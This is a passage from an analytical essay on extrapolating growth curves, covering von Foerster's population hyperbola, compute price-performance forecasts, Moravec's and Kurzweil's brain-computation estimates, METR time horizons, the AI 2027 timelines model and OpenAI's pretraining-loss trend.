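| 1970 | 3.31 | 3.70 | – | – |
| 1980 | 4.01 | 4.45 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
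| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.02 | 0.047 | 0.013 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.89 | 0.093 | 0.012 |

The formula's predictions were too low for three decades. They overtook the actual population in about 1994, were 14 percent too high in 2000, and were more than three and a half times the true figure for 2020.

Accounts of when the forecast failed differ by more than 30 years. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter around 1993, whereas Slate Star Codex dates population's departure from the hyperbola to 1961. The 1993 date is right for the size of the population. The growth rate stopped rising in roughly 1961, but in the late 1960s population was still growing by about 2 percent a year, faster than the formula's 1.7 percent. Actual growth fell below the formula's in the 1970s, but population was then about a tenth above the curve and took some two decades to fall back to it.

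A forecast can therefore look accurate long after growth has stopped following the predicted pattern. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1987 contribution to *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The title was correct, since population in 1986 was 8 percent above the formula's value, but for about a decade population had been growing more slowly than the formula required. Anyone checking a forecast from a bent curve should compare growth rates as well as levels.

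The forecast was too high even allowing for its stated margin of error. If the date when population becomes infinite is moved to 2032, near the late end of the margin, the formula still gives about 15 billion people for 2020. Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These figures suggest that population estimates from different centuries lay near the same curve, but they could not show that population would keep following it.

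#### What broke the loop

The demographer Dalkhat Ediev explains in News.at's *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026* (2026) that population growth sped up mainly because fewer people, and especially fewer children, died young. Once child mortality was low, reducing it further could add little to growth. The number of children a woman can bear also limits growth, so population could never have followed a hyperbola up to the curve's final years. Growth slowed long before it reached that limit because people chose to have fewer children.

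The economist Javier Birchenall, writing in *Science* in 2026, accepted the mathematics but objected to treating a temporary demographic change as a timeless law. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replied that the 1960 paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected some control on population to appear. The 1960 paper supports Rocha. Its forecast applied only if population kept growing as before, and it proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for holding population steady, possibly through heavy taxes on large families. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, published soon after the paper, also reported that von Foerster did not believe in the infinite population. So von Foerster was not making a foolish prediction, but his curve still became inaccurate within the next 40 years, despite having fit nearly 2,000 years of data well.

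#### A modern refit

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise with estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. The paper plots 1/N against time, which turns a hyperbola with k = 1 into a straight line that reaches zero on the date when the hyperbola goes to infinity. The estimates follow such a line only from about 1700 to 2000, and the line reaches zero in 2030. Before 1700 a much slower curve fits, and the population's yearly increase becomes about four times as large where the two curves meet. The single hyperbola of 1960 therefore covered two periods with different growth patterns.

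After 2000 the values of 1/N rise above the line. Yakovenko replaces the hyperbola with

N = 2.63 × 10¹¹ / √((2030 − t)² + 32²),

which follows the old curve in the past but peaks in 2030 at 8.23 billion instead of becoming infinite. By 2062 it falls to 5.8 billion.

This forecast already looks doubtful, and again the growth rate is a better test than the level. For 2026 the formula gives about 8.2 billion people, close to the UN's 8.3 billion, but it predicts growth of only about 0.3 percent a year, and the actual rate is about 0.85 percent. Yakovenko fitted the formula to World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's. That could explain the small difference in level but not the difference in growth. For population to peak in 2030, growth would have to fall to zero within four years.

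Yakovenko organised a conference on the subject in Vienna on 12 and 13 November 2026. Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* lists improved predictions and "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time" among the conference's topics.

### Tenfold or a thousandfold by 2030

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, made a forecast for 2030 that is now almost halfway to its date. It starts from Kurzweil's chart of computing per dollar in the twentieth century. The author added one recent graphics card, the AMD RX 7600, and judged that the trend had continued from 1900 to 2023. A double exponential fitted by eye gave a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023. If that curve continued, price-performance would improve about a thousandfold by 2030, compared with about tenfold under an ordinary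 exponential. The author stressed that both figures were rough, but guessed that the gain would be at least a hundredfold.

One commenter asked how the curve could produce a thousandfold gain in seven years. A constant doubling time of 0.93 years gives only about a 180-fold gain over that period, and Kurzweil's published formula, whose doubling time in 2023 is 0.91 years, gives about 260-fold. To reach a thousandfold, the doubling time would have to shrink much faster than it does on Kurzweil's curve.

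#### Where each path should be now

The next table shows the gain each path implies after three of the seven years. The tenfold and hundredfold paths grow at constant rates, and the thousandfold path is a log-parabola that starts with the author's doubling time of 0.93 years.

| Path | Gain by late 2030 | Gain by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Author's lowest guess | 100-fold | 7-fold |
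| Kurzweil's formula | 260-fold | 10-fold |
| Superexponential | 1,000-fold | 13-fold |

Epoch AI found that computing per dollar grew by an average of 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, it would grow 3.3-fold over three years, with a confidence interval of 2.5-fold to 4.6-fold. This assumes that growth in 2026 matched the earlier average, which is somewhat optimistic because memory prices have risen. On these figures, computing per dollar is close to the exponential path and well below all the others.

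If AI chips were as hard to forecast as transistors, one standard deviation of forecast error after three years would be a factor of 1.7. The gain predicted by Kurzweil's formula would then be about two standard deviations above the estimated gain, and the gain predicted by the exponential would be well under one standard deviation below it. This is substantial evidence for the exponential, but three years is a short test and doesn't rule out a late surge.

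#### A question of units

The forecast's record before 2023 depends heavily on how one measures speed. For 2023, Kurzweil's formula gives about 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000. The RX 7600 delivers about 8 × 10¹³ per $1,000, or 130 times less. A commenter pointed out that the author's table of chips mixes speeds for general-purpose arithmetic with speeds for the much faster circuits some chips have for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI. In the fastest 8-bit mode the commenter quotes, Nvidia's $1,600 RTX 4090 delivers about 8 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000, which is still 13 times less than the formula gives.

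Kurzweil's formula was therefore too high on either measure, and inflation since 2000 explains less than a factor of two of the error. But the choice of measure changes the size of the error tenfold, as much as the exponential path grows over all seven years. A fair comparison for 2030 will need to use the same kind of arithmetic, at the same precision, as the starting value.

#### The case for a new surge

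The author's main defence is that recent data cover only one type of hardware, graphics processors. The author argues that these are following an S-curve that will flatten, and that some new type of machine will bring computing back to the long-run trend. Nordhaus's figures lend this some support. Progress slowed until 1985 and then sped up sharply, so an exponential fitted during the slow years would have failed to predict the recovery.

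The hindcast on Nordhaus's figures contradicts the author's further claim that ten-year exponential forecasts made at any point in the last 100 years would have been too low. Least-squares lines fitted in 1965, 1970 and 1975 gave ten-year forecasts about 2, 5 and 9 times too high. A slow period can end in a surge, but it can also last for decades, and the long-run curve does not show when the next type of hardware will arrive.

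Several commenters doubted there was a good reason to choose a double exponential. One argued that transistors can't become smaller than atoms and that stacking them in layers doesn't make each one more efficient. The same commenter cited Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit at kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. A practical machine would probably need more than 100kT to keep random heat from causing errors.

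The author replied that these limits apply to chips, not prices, and that mass production could make computing cheaper even if chips stopped getting faster. Another commenter cited reports that profit made up 80 to 90 percent of the price of Nvidia's chips. Eliminating that profit would give a one-time 5- to 10-fold improvement in price-performance, so a thousandfold gain would still require a further 100- to 200-fold improvement. So far, the average price of an AI chip has risen.

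The most informative objection came from a former chip designer, who used a list of the cheapest computing in different years. Performance per dollar rose about 100-fold in the 6 years to 2003, again in the 9 years to 2012, and again in the 11 years to 2023, so the doubling time lengthened from about 11 months to 20.

The same figures allow one more hindcast, made from 2012 using only the values for 1997, 2003 and 2012. A least-squares straight line would have given a value for 2023 that was ten times too high, and a log-parabola, which bends downward here, would have given one 15 times too low. Applying the growth in Kurzweil's formula from 2012 onwards would have given a value 25 times too high. Continuing the 2003 to 2012 growth rate from the 2012 value would have been the most accurate, giving a value 2.8 times too high. The figures are rounded and there is only one forecast date, but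 the ranking agrees with the ten-year results from Nordhaus's data.

For the thousandfold forecast to come true, performance per dollar would have to double about every six months from now until late 2030. Even the author's lowest guess, a hundredfold increase, would require a doubling every ten months, whereas recent doublings have taken about 20 months.

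## Turning a growth curve into a date for human-level AI

Moravec and Kurzweil drew their curves to find out when machines would match people. By itself, a curve shows only how much computing $1,000 buys in each year. To turn it into a date for human-level AI, a forecaster needs four premises:

1. The curve continues until that date.
2. A known amount of computing matches a human brain.
3. That amount is enough to run an AI system with human abilities.
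4. Everything else the system needs, such as programs, data and training, is ready by the time the hardware is cheap.

If the four premises were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 41 percent. Fitting a curve helps assess only the first premise.

### How much computing matches a brain

Moravec began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. A human retina detects edges or motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and the programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching a retina therefore takes

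10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated the whole brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec checked this figure against Deep Blue, which played chess about as well as Kasparov with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. The estimate is consistent with Deep Blue's performance if Kasparov's brain applied about a thirtieth of its power to chess. But nobody has measured that fraction, so the check is weak. An estimate of 10 billion MIPS would also be consistent if the fraction were about one in 3,000.

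In the 1998 exchange that Hanson opened, Sandberg objected that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's estimate was 10 to 100 times too low, but Sandberg's ratio gives only 1 to 10 million MIPS, which implies that the estimate was too high.

Sandberg's other estimate really is higher than Moravec's. Sandberg groups the neurons of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, into about 10⁸ columns, each connected to about 1 percent of the others, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. If each connection carries 100 signals a second and each signal takes one instruction to handle, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions a second, 100 times Moravec's figure.

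Moravec replied that counting signals is a poor measure of useful computation, because a brain may need many signals to produce a result that a computer reaches more directly. He also defended scaling by volume, arguing that evolution can use the same tissue for one large neuron or two small ones. But he accepted that the retina might be a poor guide. His estimate would be too high if evolution packed more computation into the retina than into other tissue, and too low if the need to stay transparent limited the retina's computation.

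Kurzweil's main figure in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* is also 10¹⁶ calculations a second, for reproducing what each region of the brain does. Simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take far more:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 10² events a second × 10³ calculations per event = 10¹⁹ calculations a second.

The estimates range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁹, a factor of 100,000, and much of the gap comes from disagreement about what a machine has to copy.

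Even a correct figure for the brain would not settle the third premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that a well-designed machine could need less computing than a brain. He points out that a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things at once. A fast processor can imitate many slow ones by taking their steps in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible. This is a good reason to think that less computing could be enough in principle, but we can't infer from it how much the first successful programs will use, and they may be very wasteful.

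### How far the date moves

Let L be the natural logarithm of the threshold divided by what $1,000 buys today. Let b be the current growth rate and c the curvature. On a straight line, the threshold is L/b years away. On a log-parabola, it is

s = [−b + √(b² + 4cL)] / (2c)

years away. The table below assumes a current growth rate of 0.40, Epoch AI's recent average for AI chips. Nordhaus's post-war rates imply a curvature of 0.00225 with a standard error of 0.0022, and the first and last rows lie two standard errors either side of it.

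| Curvature | Years to 100 times today's level | Years to 1,000 times | Years to 100,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.00215 | 12.3 | 19.3 | 35.6 |
| 0 (straight line) | 11.5 | 17.3 | 28.8 |
| +0.00225 | 10.9 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| +0.00665 | 9.9 | 14.0 | 21.3 |

If the threshold is 100 times today's level, raising it tenfold delays the date by 5.8 years on the straight line and 5.0 years on the middle parabola. Raising it a thousandfold delays the date by 17 years on the straight line and 14 years on the parabola. In general, multiplying the threshold by M delays the date by ln M divided by the average growth rate over the extra years.

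The curvature has little effect on the date of a nearby threshold. Varying it across its whole range of error moves the date for a hundredfold gain by only two and a half years. Uncertainty about today's growth rate matters more, since Epoch AI's interval of 36 to 66 percent a year puts that gain between 9 and 15 years away if the rate stays constant. The curvature becomes important for a distant threshold, moving the date for a 100,000-fold gain by 14 years over the same range of error.

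A strong upward bend also makes errors in the brain estimate seem unimportant. On Kurzweil's curve, $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2023 and 10¹⁹ in 2031, so a thousandfold disagreement about the brain moves the predicted date by less than nine years. The same curve reaches Moravec's threshold in 2016. But this is reassuring only to the extent that the evidence supports the bend.

Moravec's forecasts show the effect. According to passages that commenters quote under Yudkowsky's essay, Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* estimated that a brain performs 10¹³ operations a second and predicted that a $1,000 computer would match it by 2030. Ten years later, he had raised his estimate tenfold but moved the date slightly earlier, to the 2020s, because he now thought computing power was doubling every year.

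The book also says that a thousandfold error in the conversion from neurons to computation would shift the date by "a mere 20 years", which is right if computing power doubles every two years. Yudkowsky's essay, which is partly an invented dialogue, makes the real forecast sound more precise than it was, because its imaginary Moravec allows for errors of only about seven years.

### Does computing set the pace?

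The fourth premise rests on Moravec's claim that AI programs had improved about as fast as researchers got faster computers. A vision program could follow a white line with 1 MIPS and a road with 100 MIPS. Programs that read printed text depended on hand-made descriptions of letters at 10 MIPS, but could learn unusual typefaces for themselves above 100 MIPS.

Hanson suspected that these examples were a biased sample. Many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because they thought progress there was limited by computing power. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much knowledge a program contained, where there was no reason to expect progress to follow improvements in hardware.

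Hanson also asked whose computer was supposed to matter. If it was the typical researcher's, he argued, then dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers should speed up AI. Moravec answered with a small model in which 1,000 researchers have 100 MIPS each, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. Human-level AI then arrives in year 20. It arrives in year 17 if there are 125 researchers with eight times as much computing each, and in year 14 if there are ten with a hundred times as much.

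Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in time. But as Hanson pointed out, the model doesn't include how many discoveries AI needs or how fast people make them. It therefore assumes the point in dispute, that the programs will be ready whenever the hardware is. Hanson added that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

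The computer scientist Włodzisław Duch raised a related objection in the same exchange. The fifth-generation AI project was supposed to produce machines that made huge numbers of logical inferences a second, and not much had come of it. Duch argued that AI needed the right structure as well as speed, and that researchers still didn't know how to represent complex knowledge or common sense. Moravec replied that scale mattered more than most people in AI thought. A human brain is about 1,000 times the size of a mouse's, and nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence, yet by his estimate AI had been short of computing power by a factor of 100 million. He granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got vastly more computing power, but maintained that it was the "pacing factor" under the conditions of the time.

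Yudkowsky generalized the objection, arguing that the date of human-level AI depends on three things: how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first has a reliable graph, and the forecast is unreliable if either of the other two is unknown.

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, replied in the comments that the three things had changed by very different amounts. He said that computing had grown by many powers of ten and the human labour that went into AI by only a few, so computing deserved most of the attention even in a model that included all three. Shulman acknowledged that AI was years behind Moravec's forecasts by 2021, but he thought the forecasts looked good for such a hard problem, because AI was booming at about the amount of computing Moravec had expected. Vanessa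 Kosoy, another commenter, objected that slow growth in labour doesn't mean slow growth in knowledge, because even a fixed number of researchers keep adding to it.

Chess provides some evidence for both sides. Paul Christiano reported in the same discussion that a modern program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's spending on computing. Modern hardware would have cut that spending by far more than a thousandfold, so hardware contributed more by 1995 standards. But no practical amount of hardware would bring the 1995 programs up to the standard of 2015, so reaching that level required better programs.

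#### A threshold that falls

Better programs reduce the computing needed for a given ability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates for language models, in which this requirement halves every six to eight months. If it halves every seven and a half months, it falls at an exponential rate of 1.1 a year. Adding this to the growth rate of 0.40 a year in computing per dollar shortens the time needed to close a hundredfold gap from eleven and a half years to about three. Any plausible curvature in the hardware trend has a much smaller effect.

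But the rate may not apply to human-level AI, because it describes how quickly developers reduced the compute needed to train for abilities that AI already had, not how quickly they approach a new one. The rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also reports that the compute requirement falls several-fold each year, but adds that relaxing the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

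A well-known forecast shows how much depends on this rate. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated when people could afford to train an AI system on the scale of a brain. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10 percent chance of "transformative AI" by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. Astral Codex Ten's later *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* notes that only one study of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra made the forecast.

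### Moravec's forecast in late 2026

Moravec predicted that computers powerful enough for humanlike robots would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. Whether this has come true depends on what counts as an instruction. In 2023 an ordinary graphics card, the RX 7600, delivered about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second per $1,000. Prices have nearly doubled since 1998, so that is about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000 in 1998 dollars, just above the power Moravec thought such robots would need. In its fastest 8-bit mode, the RTX 4090 exceeded that level several times over.

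A general-purpose desktop chip with 16 cores, each completing four instructions per clock cycle at 5 gigahertz, reaches 320,000 MIPS, about 1/300 of the human-level threshold. At a growth rate of 0.40 a year, closing that gap would take another 14 years.

Graphics cards seem the fairer comparison, because Moravec derived the threshold from image processing, which suits them well, and rated Deep Blue by what its special chips could do. Dan Clemmensen, an engineer in the Hanson exchange, similarly looked to specialized hardware in 1998. He guessed that less than $6,000 worth of reprogrammable chips could match Deep Blue and that the hardware for human-level AI therefore already existed. But Deep Blue had a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain, so by Clemmensen's guess, enough chips to reach that figure would have cost about $180,000.

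The forecast did worse on memory. Moravec estimated that a brain holds the equivalent of 100 million megabytes and expected memory to keep pace with speed, as it had throughout the history of computing. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, so holding that much would take more than 4,000 cards, costing over $6 million.

Kurzweil's prediction of 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2023 was wrong. At a growth rate of 0.40, graphics cards would reach that threshold in about 2029 in their fastest mode and 2035 in ordinary arithmetic.

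AI systems can now do much, but not all, of what Moravec hoped for. A model from OpenAI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on tasks that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports steady progress on tasks that a computer can check but weaker results on those that require judgment. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

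Some recent progress fits Moravec's view of scale. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes Anthropic as attributing its models' gains in robotics to "much more general scaling" rather than to work on robotics. But the computing came from data centres, not from cheap machines. Moravec did expect developers to train robots on larger computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in the robot. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Moravec's training computer, at 10¹⁷ operations a second, would need 32 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. So even models that use less computing than many people assumed take far more training than he had in mind.

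If human-level AI arrives in 2029, that will fit Moravec's threshold of 10¹⁴ and an 18-month doubling time from 1999 onwards. It will fit Kurzweil's threshold of 10¹⁶ just as well, because at current growth graphics cards reach it in their fastest mode in about the same year. The arrival would show that Moravec was roughly right about the date, but not which threshold was correct, even though the two differ a hundredfold. It also wouldn't be evidence that computing had grown faster than exponentially, because both routes to 2029 assume only exponential growth. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by 2040, the error is probably in the third or fourth premise, and the hardware curve could still be right.

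### The same choice of curve in forecasts of AI abilities

Many recent forecasts avoid the brain estimate by extrapolating a measure of what AI systems can do. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that a model can complete about half the time, based on how long they take skilled people. These forecasts still depend on the choice of curve. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the horizon doubled every 7 months on METR's original estimate but about every 3.5 months among newer models. A thousandfold increase takes nearly six years at the slower pace and less than three at the faster one.

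#### The curve in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which describes AI systems overtaking people within a few years. One version of the timelines model behind it assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. This is a hyperbola, because the doubling time falls at a steady rate until it reaches zero. If the first doubling takes D months, n doublings take

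10D(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

months, and infinitely many take 10D. The next table starts with a doubling time of four months and compares this curve with two alternatives.

| Each doubling takes | Months to 8-fold | Months to 1,000-fold | Months to a millionfold | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same time | 12 | 40 | 80 | Never |
| 5 percent less time | 11.4 | 32 | 51 | 80 |
| 10 percent less time | 10.8 | 26 | 35 | 40 |

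In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model. One of its main points was that this curve reaches infinity within a few years wherever the time horizon starts, so the result hardly depends on how capable AI is today. The table confirms this. On the 10 percent curve, a system that needs a thousandfold gain to reach some goal takes 26 months. A system a thousand times less capable, with the same first doubling time, needs a millionfold gain but takes only 35 months. titotal also objected that the curve fitted past data poorly and that the model's creators had given little reason for choosing it.

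The authors accepted some of the technical criticisms and revised the model, but they defended faster-than-exponential growth as a serious possibility. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an AI system that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also be able to manage several months. This is the usual argument for faster-than-exponential growth, and it is a good reason to expect doubling times to shrink at some point. It doesn't establish when they will start to shrink or whether each will be 5 or 10 percent shorter than the last. That is hard to tell from a year of data, because the three curves in the table reach an eightfold gain within about five weeks of one another.

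Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of AI ability for acceleration and found strong evidence of it in three. It fitted straight lines, hyperbolas and other curves to each measure and checked how well they predicted data not used in the fit. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

A speed-up of this kind may be a single change of pace. In a late 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger observed that the pace of progress roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025, with a steady trend before and after each change. OpenAI led the field after the first change and Anthropic after the second, so someone who follows only the best model at each date sees two speed-ups and may infer continuing acceleration, although each company sped up only once.

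#### The break in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of the company's pretraining loss, which *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes as a shared measure of progress. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

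Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the results for 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, gives METR's range for the speedup as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

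The data themselves could account for part of the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the test set was small and that during the period OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces.

If the break is real, it may still be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. In that case, the average over the whole period, about 0.047 a year, would predict future progress better than the latest slope. That average is twice the old rate but less than a third of the new one. We can't tell from the fitted lines whether this is a burst of delayed progress or a lasting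 change of pace, because both look the same until the burst ends.

Loss can also fall faster without ability growing faster. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities nor METR's shows a matching break. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use the text they write while working on a problem, which loss does not measure. Kaplan (2026) similarly reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, greatly improved Anthropic's models while hardly changing their loss.

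The loss curve therefore has the same gap as Moravec's hardware curve. Extending the loss curve gives a loss for 2028, but nobody knows which loss corresponds to human-level AI. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.
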